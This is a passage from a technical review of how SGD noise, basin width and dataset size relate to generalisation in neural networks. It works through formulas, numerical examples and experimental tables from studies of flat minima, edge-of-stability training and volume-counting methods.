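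The same pattern appeared when both layers were trained. The peak was near 19 hidden units, since each unit has 16 weights and $19\times16 \approx 300$. When the labels were nearly noise-free and only the output weights were trained, the largest students did well even without stopping early. Networks trained on 1,024 images to tell handwritten sevens from nines behaved similarly, although the peak was less distinct because training was shorter.

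### Strong patterns first

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, extended the theory to networks with several outputs. Their teacher contains a few patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs with some strength $\bar s$. Noise in the labels adds many weaker, meaningless patterns. The student learns a pattern that appears in the data with strength $\hat s$ at around the time

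$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{2\hat s}\ln\left(\frac{\hat s}{\epsilon}-1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is its small starting strength. Strong patterns come first.

Suppose there are half as many outputs as inputs, the noise has the same strength as in the rest of the paper, and the teacher has one pattern of strength 3. That pattern appears in the noisy data with strength 3.25, while the strongest noise pattern has strength 1.71. If $\epsilon = 0.001$, the student learns the teacher's pattern at about $1.2\tau$ and starts to fit the noise at about $2.2\tau$. Stopping between these times gives a low out-of-sample error. A teacher pattern weaker than 0.84 leaves no detectable trace in the data, so the student can't learn it however long it trains.

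The lowest error on this curve depends on the strengths of the teacher's patterns and barely on the student's size, provided the student is large enough to represent them. The curves also explain why networks fit random labels more slowly than real ones. Randomising the labels spreads the variation over many weak patterns, which take longer to learn.

Stopping early is not the best possible method here either. In the example, the pattern has a true strength of 3, but the best strength for the student is about 2.75, because noise also tilted the pattern's direction. Gradient descent passes through 2.75 on its way to 3.25, so a student learning one pattern can stop there. With several patterns, it overshoots on the strong ones before it has learned the weak ones. Lampinen and Ganguli describe a method that sets each strength separately, without gradient descent, and prove that it does at least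 as well as a student stopped at the best time.

Their exact solution assumes that the student's patterns already point in the same directions as those in the data. Students with random starting weights reached almost the same lowest error, but somewhat later, with a longer delay in deeper networks. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) gives a theory of the training and test curves without this assumption, for networks of different widths and depths. Lampinen and Ganguli also trained nonlinear networks on the same tasks. These learned in similar stages but began to overfit earlier, especially the deeper ones, probably because noise patterns can build on strong patterns the network has already learned.

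## Does the noise in SGD push training towards wide basins?

In the linear network, gradient noise could do little to improve predictions, because it faded as the student fitted its examples. A nonlinear network has many separate basins that make different predictions, so noise could affect predictions through which basin training ends in. Zhang and colleagues argue that the noise steers SGD towards wide basins, because it is strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest.

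### The shape of the noise

The covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla l_i\nabla l_i^{\mathsf T} - \nabla u\,\nabla u^{\mathsf T}$$

measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. Averaging $b$ independent gradients divides it by $b$. SGD usually picks each batch without repeats, so a large batch also starts to resemble the whole data set, and for large $P$ the covariance of the gradient noise is

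$$\frac{1}{b}\left(1-\frac{b}{P}\right)C.$$

With 500 examples and batches of 50, the factor in front of $C$ is 0.018, so the standard deviation of the noise is about 13% of the spread between single examples.

At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so $C$ is the average of $\nabla l\,\nabla l^{\mathsf T}$. Zhang and colleagues set this equal to the Hessian, which is correct if the answers occur with the probabilities that the model gives them. To see why, let the loss be $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the observed answer. Differentiating twice gives

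$$\nabla^2 l = \nabla l\,\nabla l^{\mathsf T} - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

We average the last term over the possible answers by weighting each answer by its probability $p$, which leaves the sum of $\nabla^2 p$. The probabilities always add up to one, so this sum is zero, and the average of $\nabla l\,\nabla l^{\mathsf T}$ equals the Hessian.

For the coin that came up heads three times in four tosses, the gradient with respect to the log-odds at the best fit is −0.25 for each head and 0.75 for the tail. The average squared gradient is 0.1875, which equals the curvature, $0.75\times0.25$. When this equality holds, the gradient noise has 100 times as much variance in a direction with curvature 100 as in a direction with curvature 1.

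For regression with half the squared error as the loss, the gradient of one example is its error times the gradient of the model's output. If the size of the errors does not depend on the input, $C$ is the Hessian times the variance of the errors. This no longer holds when some outputs are noisier than others, because the noisier outputs contribute more to $C$ than to the Hessian. If the label noise has variance 1 in one output and 100 in another, the total variance of the gradients can lie anywhere between 1 and 100 times the trace of the Hessian. Xu and colleagues prove the general version of this bound, although their Theorem 2 prints it with the two quantities swapped. They suggest that uneven noise may explain why transformers move into sharper regions during training, since common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

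The match between $C$ and the Hessian also breaks down when the model fits every example. For squared error, an example with zero error has zero gradient, so $C$ is zero even though the Hessian is not. Something similar happens if a two-class network gives 99% probability to the right label of every training image. With respect to the log-odds, each example's squared gradient is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, and its curvature is $0.99\times0.01 = 0.0099$. The noise variance is therefore about 1% of what it would be if $C$ equalled the Hessian. The equality fails because the network gives 1% probability to wrong labels that never occur in the training set.

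This is awkward for the 2018 argument, which concerns undersampled models. Those are the models most able to interpolate, so the noise that should move them into wide basins is the noise that dies away. It has to do its work before the fit is complete. (In one-pass training every batch is new, so the noise need not fade in this way.)

### Inside a quadratic basin

We can still calculate what noise with the Hessian's shape would do. Take a quadratic basin and let $x$ be the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. If $b$ is much smaller than $P$, the noise variance in that direction is $\lambda/b$, and each step gives

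$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t - \eta\xi_t.$$

After many steps the variance $v$ of $x$ stops changing, so $v = (1-\eta\lambda)^2v + \eta^2\lambda/b$. Solving for $v$ gives

$$v = \frac{\eta}{b(2-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{\eta}{2b}$$

when $\eta\lambda$ is small. The curvature has cancelled. Steep directions pull the parameters back harder, but their noise is stronger by just enough to compensate, so SGD spreads equally far in every direction. The average loss above the bottom is $\tfrac12\lambda v$ per direction, which adds up to

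$$\frac{\eta}{4b}\operatorname{tr}H.$$

In a posterior, by contrast, the variance is $1/(P\lambda)$, and every direction adds the same $1/(2P)$ to the loss. The table compares the two for $\eta = 0.02$, $b = 10$ and $P = 1{,}000$, using the small-step formula.

| Curvature λ | Variance under SGD | Variance in the posterior | Added loss under SGD | Added loss in the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
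| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

Compared with the posterior, SGD spreads too far along steep directions and not far enough along flat ones. Halving the batch size doubles the spread of SGD without changing the posterior, while doubling the amount of data halves the posterior variance without changing the spread of small-batch SGD. The "temperature" of SGD, $\eta/b$, is therefore a different quantity from the $1/\alpha$ in the 2018 free energy.

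Noise of this shape does penalise narrow basins. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $b = 50$, then $\eta/4b = 0.0005$. In a basin with a minimum loss of 0.10 and a Hessian trace of 200, SGD has an average loss of 0.20. In a basin with a minimum loss of 0.15 and a trace of 20, its average loss is 0.16. SGD therefore has a higher average loss in the basin with the lower minimum, and it needs a smaller fluctuation to escape from that basin.

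If the noise were equally strong in all directions, the parameters would settle into a distribution proportional to $e^{-u/T}$ with $T = \eta\sigma^2/2b$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single example's gradient in each direction. When $T = 1/P$, this is the Bayesian posterior without the prior. Smith and Le show that adding noise of exactly the right strength to full-batch gradient descent makes it visit each basin in proportion to the basin's evidence. They propose that minibatch noise has a similar effect, but acknowledge that it is not equally strong in all directions.

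Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derive the same kind of distribution for networks whose output does not depend on the overall size of the weights, such as those with normalisation layers. With an ordinary learning rate and an L2 penalty, their temperature is proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the penalty strength. Quadrupling the learning rate only doubles the temperature, because the weights also grow and each step becomes smaller relative to them. Their derivation assumes equal noise in all directions.

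Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto studied the unequal case in 2018. They found that SGD still minimises a free energy with a temperature proportional to $\eta/b$, but the energy term is generally not the training loss. In the quadratic basin above, for example, the energy term is a round bowl, however stretched the real basin is. If the directions of strongest noise do not line up with the steepest directions of the loss, the parameters also circulate around the minimum. They concluded that SGD in deep networks tends to move in closed loops instead of converging to a point.

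### Moving between basins

A preference for wide basins matters only if SGD can leave a narrow one. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested when SGD can move between valleys. They trained a network on MNIST with batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At various moments they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which descends into whichever valley the parameters are in. They counted two of the resulting networks as being in the same valley if they misclassified nearly the same test images.

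Early on, the valley kept changing, and later switches led to flatter valleys with lower test loss. After a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call freezing, every switch led to much the same solution. In most settings, freezing happened by the time the network first classified all its training images correctly. They also varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs of each combination. A larger $\eta/b$ delayed freezing and led to flatter final solutions, although test accuracy varied only weakly.

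They measure flatness by the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, which rescaling the layers can change. They argue that rescaling affected all the full-batch continuations similarly. That argument may not be enough, because SGD noise can also balance the layers, so a longer noisy phase could lead to parameters that look flatter but compute the same function. But the misclassified images and the test loss changed too, so SGD was not just moving between parameters that compute the same function.

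Yang and colleagues also noticed that simple theory predicts the opposite dependence on noise. In their model of two valleys of equal depth, one flatter than the other, the chance of being in the flatter valley after a long time is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{-1/2}e^{-A/\eta\sigma}},$$

where $\gamma > 1$ is the ratio of their flatnesses, $\sigma$ is now the overall strength of the noise, and $A$ grows with the barrier between them. If $\gamma = 2$ and $A/\eta\sigma = 2$, the chance is 91%. Doubling the noise lowers it to 79%, because stronger noise makes it easier to leave either valley. In training, however, the barrier rises as the loss falls. Strong noise keeps the parameters moving until the barrier is higher and the preference for the flatter valley is stronger, and the parameters freeze in at that point.

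Timing also limits what we can learn from results about the distribution SGD would reach if it ran forever. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives such a result for two minima with equal loss, using a measure of sharpness adjusted for the geometry of the model's predictions. If the curvature is the same in all $N$ directions, the ratio of the minima's probabilities is the inverse ratio of their sharpnesses to the power $N/2$, up to a bounded factor. With 100 parameters, a minimum that is 10% sharper would be about 117 times less likely. The paper adds that the preference for the flatter minimum becomes stronger as $\eta/b$ falls. But a run with little noise may never cross from one basin to the other, and so would not show this preference.

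### Drifting along a valley

Noise can also move the parameters along a connected set of minima without crossing any barrier, as it does when it balances the layers of a linear network. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, explain this by treating SGD as smooth downhill motion on a slightly different loss. A step of finite size cuts corners that a smooth path would follow. The leading correction for full-batch gradient descent is to add $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla u\|^2$ to the loss. Making the same correction for each batch and averaging over batches adds

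$$\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla u\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4b}\operatorname{tr}C$$

if the batches are independent draws. On a set of minima, only the second term remains. If $C$ equals the Hessian, it is $(\eta/4b)\operatorname{tr}H$, which is also the excess loss in the quadratic basin.

Arditi and colleagues tested this on the two-weight chain with noisy labels $y = x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ and $\varepsilon$ both have variance 1. With squared-error loss, the average squared gradient on the valley $w_1w_2 = 1$ is $4(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. At their settings of $\eta = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, the extra penalty is 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1.0 at (10, 0.1). In the experiments, SGD quickly reached the valley and then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

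With several inputs and outputs, the balance depends on the label noise. Arditi and colleagues predicted that the first layer's stretch in each direction should grow with the fourth root of the label noise, so a direction with 16 times as much noise should be stretched twice as much. Networks trained with SGD closely matched this. They then wrote each layer as one plus a product of two matrices, which does not change the functions the network can represent. In this form, the extra weights collapsed to zero even without a penalty on large weights. The solution SGD tends to reach can therefore depend on how the model is written.

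The analysis keeps only the leading correction in the learning rate and does not prove that SGD converges to the predicted solutions. The predictions were less accurate when the directions of the input variation and the label noise were not aligned. The experiments drew fresh examples at every step, so the noise and the resulting penalty never vanished, as they would have if the model had fitted a fixed training set exactly.

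### The 2018 comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the structure of the noise matters by comparing SGD with two alternatives on their small aeroplane-or-car classifier. They ran each method 50 times from random starting weights, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Method | Training | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8,000 passes through the 500 images in batches of 50, which is 80,000 steps | The difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient |
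| Langevin dynamics | 80,000 steps with the full gradient plus random noise | Independent for each weight, with a variance estimated from ten batches of 50 |
| Gradient descent | 80,000 steps with the full gradient | None |

After the SGD and Langevin runs, they continued training without noise until every component of the gradient was below $3\times10^{-5}$, and they ran plain gradient descent to the same threshold. They then computed the entropy of each solution from its Hessian. SGD's solutions had a higher average entropy than those from the Langevin runs or gradient descent, so they concluded that the direction-dependent noise steers SGD towards wide minima.

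The comparison supports a narrower conclusion. The Langevin noise also depended on direction, because its variance differed between weights. But it had no correlations between weights, so its strongest and weakest directions were those of individual weights.

The noise may also have differed in size between SGD and the Langevin runs. SGD multiplies its gradient noise by the learning rate, but the printed formula for the Langevin runs does not. If the code followed the formula, the Langevin noise had ten times the standard deviation of SGD's. According to the text, the magnitudes were the same, so the formula may be a misprint, but the result depends on which is right.

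The entropy was calculated using the rule that discards small eigenvalues, and it changes when layers become unbalanced. Unlike independent noise, SGD noise pulls layers towards balance, so SGD solutions could have higher entropy without predicting any better. Zhang and colleagues did not report the out-of-sample error of the Langevin and gradient descent solutions, which would have helped to settle this. All the solutions also fitted the training images perfectly, so the test could not show whether SGD gives up some fit in exchange for width.

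### Batch size and the noise scale

Earlier evidence came from varying the batch size. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that, at a fixed learning rate, large batches led to sharper minima and usually lower test accuracy. Small batches helped most at the start of training, which fits the later finding that the choice of valley is settled early. In 2017 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues argued that the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/b$, controls the width of the final minimum, so the learning rate should double when the batch size does.

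Smith and Le found that more noise helps only up to a point. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, so it had about 600 parameters per image. They used a learning rate of 1 and no regularisation. After 10,000 steps, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The network could not train at all with batches smaller than about 10.

To explain where the peak lies, they treated SGD as a continuous random process and calculated the strength of its noise, which they call the *noise scale*:

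$$g = \eta\left(\frac{P}{b}-1\right)\approx\frac{\eta P}{b}.$$

If there is a best value of $g$, the best batch size is proportional to both the learning rate and the number of examples. Momentum $m$, which carries over part of each step into the next, multiplies $g$ by $1/(1-m)$, so the best batch size should grow by the same factor.

All three predictions held in their experiments, at least over some range. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, up to a rate of about 3, above which accuracy fell. It was proportional to the number of training examples only above about 20,000 examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so this evidence covers at most a threefold range.

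The dependence on $P$ is the most interesting result for the Bayesian account. Since the best $\eta P/b$ is constant, the best $\eta/b$ falls as $1/P$, as the temperature of the posterior does. For a network of fixed size, $1/\alpha$ also falls as $1/P$. But Smith and Le did not vary the number of parameters, which would have tested $1/\alpha$ more directly. They also measured test accuracy rather than the width of the minima, so other benefits of noise could produce the same peak.

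More recently, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) found that test accuracy was 2.25 percentage points higher with batches of 32 than with batches of 2,048, even though the learning rate was scaled in proportion to batch size. Every network classified all its training images correctly, so the noise affected which solution SGD found.

### Measuring SGD's temperature

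The free energy picture predicts that SGD at a fixed learning rate should act as if it were minimising $U - TS$, where $U$ is the average training loss, $S$ is the entropy of the distribution of weights that SGD visits, and $T$ is a temperature. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* by training two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10. One had 8 channels and could not fit the whole training set, while the other had 64 channels and could.

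They kept the weights on a sphere of fixed radius, so that the weights' size could not alter the effective learning rate, and trained for 1.6 million steps with batches of 128. They estimated the entropy from the distances between neighbouring points among 1,000 successive positions of the weights. For each learning rate, they then looked for a temperature at which the observed loss and entropy gave a lower free energy than those observed at other learning rates. This temperature is the slope $dU/dS$, the extra loss per unit of extra entropy.

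In the small network, the temperature was positive and rose steadily with the learning rate, except at very small rates, where training had not settled, and very large ones, where it was close to a random walk. The large network behaved similarly for learning rates from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$. At lower rates, its loss and entropy both kept falling and the slope $dU/dS$ fell towards zero, so SGD was simply minimising the loss.

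Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that SGD's noise vanishes at interpolation. They illustrate this with a sphere on which each training example has zero loss along one great circle. Two different great circles always cross, so with two examples SGD can settle at a crossing, where both gradients are zero. Three great circles usually have no point in common, so with three examples the gradients keep pointing in different directions and SGD never settles.

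The large network was between these extremes. During training, its typical batch gradient shrank roughly as the 0.78 power of the full gradient, whereas full interpolation would require a power of 1. The power was closer to 1 when the network was trained on fewer images.

The experiment shows well that the noise depends on whether the network can fit its data, but it gives only modest support to the free-energy account. For each learning rate, the method picks a temperature that makes the observed loss and entropy optimal, so it tests only whether such a temperature exists and rises with the learning rate. Loss and entropy would pass this test whenever each further increase in entropy comes with a larger increase in loss. The entropy $S$ also measures how widely SGD moves in one run, whereas the 2018 entropy measures the curvature at the bottom of a basin, so the experiment does not test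 whether SGD favours wide basins over narrow ones.

### The limit set by the step size

Gradient descent avoids some narrow basins even without noise. In the quadratic basin, each noiseless step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda > 2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so the parameters jump back and forth across the minimum and land further away each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 20.

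Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in full-batch training the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise until it reaches this limit of $2/\eta$, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall. With SGD the eigenvalue levels off lower, especially for small batches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the gap by tracking the position $x$ along the steepest direction and the amount $y$ by which the largest eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$.

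Training raises the curvature at some rate $r$, while swings across the valley push the parameters towards places where it is lower, with some strength $c$. The average change in $y$ per step is therefore

$$\eta\left(r-\frac{c}{2}\langle x^2\rangle\right),$$

which is zero when $\langle x^2\rangle = 2r/c$. Each step also multiplies $x$ by $-(1+\eta y)$ and adds gradient noise with variance $\sigma_b^2$ along the steepest direction. Noise makes the swings grow, so $\langle x^2\rangle$ can stay constant only if $y$ is negative. Solving for $y$ puts the largest eigenvalue at about

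$$\frac{2}{\eta}-\frac{\eta c\,\sigma_b^2}{4r}.$$

If nothing else changes, halving the batch size doubles the noise variance and therefore the gap. With a full batch, the gap is zero. Liao and colleagues report good agreement with measurements on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

So noise lowers the curvature here, but much of the effect attributed to SGD may come from the learning rate alone. The limit applies only to the steepest direction, whereas the entropy $s$ averages over all directions. In the 2018 classifier, halving the largest of the 1,320 eigenvalues would raise $s$ by less than 0.0003. Limiting the largest eigenvalue is therefore a much weaker constraint than preferring basins with a large volume.

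### Training without the noise

If gradient noise were essential, full-batch training should fail even when carefully set up. Plain full-batch training often does fail. In the 2026 comparison of batch sizes described above, full-batch gradient descent reached 32.71% test accuracy, compared with 85.52% for SGD with batches of 32. But the full-batch network did not fit its training data well either, so this was partly a failure to train and is weak evidence about which minima generalise.

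In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with full-batch gradients, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at once. It reached 95.68% accuracy on new images, comparable to a well-tuned SGD baseline, when both methods used randomly altered copies of the training images. A version without random alterations or any other randomness in the gradients still exceeded 95%.

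Full-batch training needed more steps and aggressive *gradient clipping*, which shortens any step based on an unusually large gradient. It also needed an explicit penalty, motivated by SGD's implicit penalty on the average squared gradient. In plots of the loss around the trained networks, default full-batch training had ended in a sharp region and the modified version in a flatter one.

These results show that minibatch noise is not necessary for good generalisation on this task, but they are compatible with the idea that flat regions help and that noise is a way to reach them with little computation. SGD is also far more efficient, because each step uses only a small part of the data. It is less clear whether tuning can always recover the benefit of small batches. Geiping and colleagues cite work in which longer training and better settings removed the disadvantage of moderately large batches,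 but also a 2020 study that found a significant gap even after a search for the best learning rate.

Smith and Le had already seen a sign that other methods could replace the noise. When they added an L2 penalty to their MNIST network, the gap between small-batch and full-batch training shrank considerably. The full-batch network with the penalty was slightly less accurate than the small-batch network without it, but had a lower test loss. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes that SGD penalises an estimate of how much the trained model would change with a different sample of data, and reports that adding such an estimate to the loss as an explicit penalty also works.

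## Do wide basins have lower out-of-sample error in experiments?

A preference for wide basins would help SGD generalise only if networks in wide basins had lower out-of-sample error than networks in narrow ones. Researchers have tested this by varying the starting weights, the training method or the amount of training data, and the answer depends on which they vary. When they train the same network repeatedly from different starting weights, the runs that end in wider basins tend to be more accurate. The evidence from different training methods is mixed. More training data improves accuracy but makes basins narrower.

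### Repeated runs on the same images

Zhang and colleagues trained their aeroplane-or-car classifier with SGD 50 times and tested each solution on 2,000 images outside the training set. Solutions with higher entropy tended to make fewer mistakes.

Since all the networks fitted the training images, the experiment tests only whether width matters among equally good fits. With $u$ close to zero and a tiny penalty on large weights, the free energy is roughly $-s/\alpha$, so the solution with the highest entropy has the lowest free energy for any $\alpha$. Testing the trade-off between fit and width would require solutions with different training errors and training sets of different sizes.

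Even among equally good fits, entropy may track the error only because it tracks some other property. In the linear network, that property was the size of the weights. In a classifier, entropy also depends on the network's confidence, because the curvature with respect to the log-odds, $p(1-p)$, shrinks as the probability $p$ of the right label approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 divides this curvature by about ten. If every eigenvalue falls by that factor, $s$ rises by $\tfrac12\ln 10 \approx 1.15$, even though the network's label for each image is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues stopped training when the gradient was small enough, not when the loss reached a set value, so some of the differences in entropy may reflect how confident the networks had become.

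### Counting every setting that fits

The Hessian describes the bottom of a single basin, but we can also measure how much of parameter space good predictors occupy in total. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Entao Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating a network as a molecule, with each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy. The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings that have a given training loss and test accuracy. To keep this volume finite, the paper restricts every weight to between $-2/\sqrt{W}$ and $2/\sqrt{W}$, where $W$ is the width of the network. This amounts to a flat prior over a box.

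Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with the Wang–Landau method, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. The method takes random steps through the parameter settings and keeps a running estimate $g$ of the volume for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. It accepts a step with probability $\min(1, g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}})$, so it accepts a move to a combination with a 1,000 times larger estimate only once in 1,000 tries on average. At every step it also raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes a return less likely. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to proportional to the true volumes. For larger networks, they used a version that moves all the weights at once, as in a simulation of moving molecules.

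For each level of training loss, they compared the typical test performance of all parameter settings with that loss to the test performance of trained networks with the same loss. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for the trained networks.

| Task | Training examples | Parameters | α | Typical settings compared with trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating two spirals of points | 40 | 116 | 0.34 | Much higher accuracy |
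| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | 0.11 | Lower loss |
| MNIST digits | 250 | 362 | 0.69 | 76% accuracy against 68% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,500 | 43,604 | 0.06 | Much higher accuracy |
| Electronic properties of polymers | 449 | 38,501 | 0.01 | Slightly lower or similar loss |
| Predicting a spiral pattern, narrowest network | 250 | 1,051 | 0.24 | Lower loss |
| Predicting a spiral pattern, widest network | 250 | 1,005,001 | 0.0002 | No clear difference |

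The MNIST figures are for a training loss of about 0.04. As a check, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary molecular simulation of the same network at a low temperature. Its test accuracy slowly climbed towards 76%, even when they counted only moments with a training loss between 0.040 and 0.041. Since the loss barely changed, the improvement must have come from moving to more typical parameter settings.

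*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an earlier study with the same counting method, found that small trained networks had much lower test accuracy than typical settings did. It used Adam on the whole training set at once, so the result does not concern SGD's noise.

The advantage of typical settings shrank as networks became wider. It had disappeared by a width of 1,000 in the spiral prediction task, and it also shrank in the house-price, digit and polymer tasks. (Yang and colleagues trained the spiral prediction networks with Adam because SGD did much worse.) Training a very wide network may already lead to typical settings, which would leave nothing to gain from sampling them.

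These experiments are good evidence that most parameter settings that fit the data well also predict well, at least in small networks. They aren't evidence that a wide basin predicts better than a narrow one, because the volumes include every basin, and a huge number of narrow basins can have more total volume than a few wide ones.

The experiments do offer some evidence on the trade-off between fit and width. In the two-spirals and MNIST tasks, the accuracy of typical settings rose as the training loss fell, then levelled off at losses of about 0.05 and 0.02 respectively. Below those levels, a better fit made little difference, so stopping there would have neither harmed nor improved the predictions.

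Typical settings do not always predict so well. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit every training example, and the resulting networks predicted worse than ones trained with SGD. This method is so slow that they could use at most 32 examples from two classes. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They applied Wang–Landau counting to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, so $\alpha$ was never above 0.008. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

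By the analogy between scarce data and high temperature, volume should matter most when examples are scarcest, but that is where choosing by volume did worst relative to gradient training. This doesn't contradict the analogy, because volume can determine where the posterior lies even if the parameters there predict poorly. With 30 images, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, and a flat prior over strings of +1 and −1 may suit images badly.

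### More data, narrower basins

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured basins one at a time. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in a random direction until the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1, and recorded the distance $r$. Repeating this for many directions gives an estimate of the volume,

$$V \approx V_1 \times \text{average of } r^N,$$

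where $V_1$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $N$ dimensions. They used 500 directions for each basin. They also scaled each direction to match the size of the weights in each part of the network, which reduces the effect of rescaling layers.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. It misses any part of the basin that a straight line from the centre cannot reach, and the true volume is often infinite. It also depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances. In a network with 10,000 parameters, a direction in which the basin extends 1% further contributes $1.01^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as much to the average, so one unusually long distance can make a narrow basin look wide. Fan and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice because the basins' volumes differed by far more than the estimation errors. They saw similar trends with only 50 directions.

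In the main experiment, they trained networks on larger and larger portions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compared the networks' basins on the loss landscape of a small portion. On the landscape of 60 MNIST images, a network trained on just those 60 had a wider basin than one trained on all 60,000, whether width was measured by the longest, average or shortest distance. Yet the network with the wider basin classified only about 67.5% of new images correctly, compared with 97.7% for the one with the narrower basin.

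The ranking changed when the researchers added data to the landscape. A network trained on only 60 images gets about a third of new ones wrong. On a landscape of 600 images, it should make about 175 mistakes among the 540 new ones, so its training loss is far above the threshold and its basin disappears. A network trained on all 600 still fits them. In the image tasks, the network trained on a given amount of data always had a wider basin on the landscape for that amount than networks trained on more. Basins also became narrower overall as data was added. For a simple network on MNIST, the longest distance fell roughly as $P^{-0.18}$, so a thousandfold increase in data made it about 3.6 times shorter. For a similar network on CIFAR-10, the exponent was −0.34, so the same increase made it about ten times shorter.

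When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the basins usually became even narrower, and the networks predicted badly. So the narrow basins on a small dataset's landscape include some of the best predictors and many of the worst.

In these results, adding data changed the energies of the basins as well as the temperature, so the landscape was not fixed. In the free energy, $u$ and $s$ are properties of the basin, and data size enters only through $1/\alpha$. All the basins in this comparison fit the 60 images almost perfectly. When two basins have the same $u$ and $h$, the wider one has the lower free energy at every value of $\alpha$, so cooling alone can never favour the narrower one. The narrower basin was favoured in the experiment because the new images raised the training error of the wide basin.

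The free-energy formula can still hold for each training set if we recalculate $u$ and $s$ for each one. Treating the landscape as fixed is reasonable when there are many examples per parameter, because adding more then hardly changes the average loss. It is a poor approximation in the undersampled case, which the 2018 theory is meant to explain.

Fan and colleagues treat the narrow, accurate basins as counterexamples to the idea that flat minima generalise better, and they are if we compare one basin with another. But finding them took up to 59,940 extra labelled images. Someone with only 60 images cannot tell these basins from the narrow ones that predict badly, so the wide basin may still be the best choice. Similarly, 0.80 was a sensible estimate for the coin that came up heads three times out of three, even though later tosses suggested a value near 0.60.

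The pattern did not always hold on two small tasks, classifying points on a rolled-up surface and arithmetic modulo 97. The basin that training found was sometimes smaller than basins from larger datasets, but the differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many small basins that training usually lands in one of them, but they did not count the basins.

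Networks trained on modular arithmetic can *grok*, meaning that they fit the training examples early but learn to predict new ones only much later. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data without adding examples, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the basin steadily shrank.

### Different training methods

When Fan and colleagues held the data fixed, they found the traditional pattern, with smaller batches leading to larger basins and better accuracy. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a variant of SGD that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, had the same effects, although the improvements in accuracy were modest.

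Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found nearly the opposite with different measures of width. They trained networks from ten sets of starting weights, using the same sets and data order for every training method. They compared plain training against training with weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights), data augmentation (random rotations and crops of the training images) or SAM. The table gives the averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Despite its name, a higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum.

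| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

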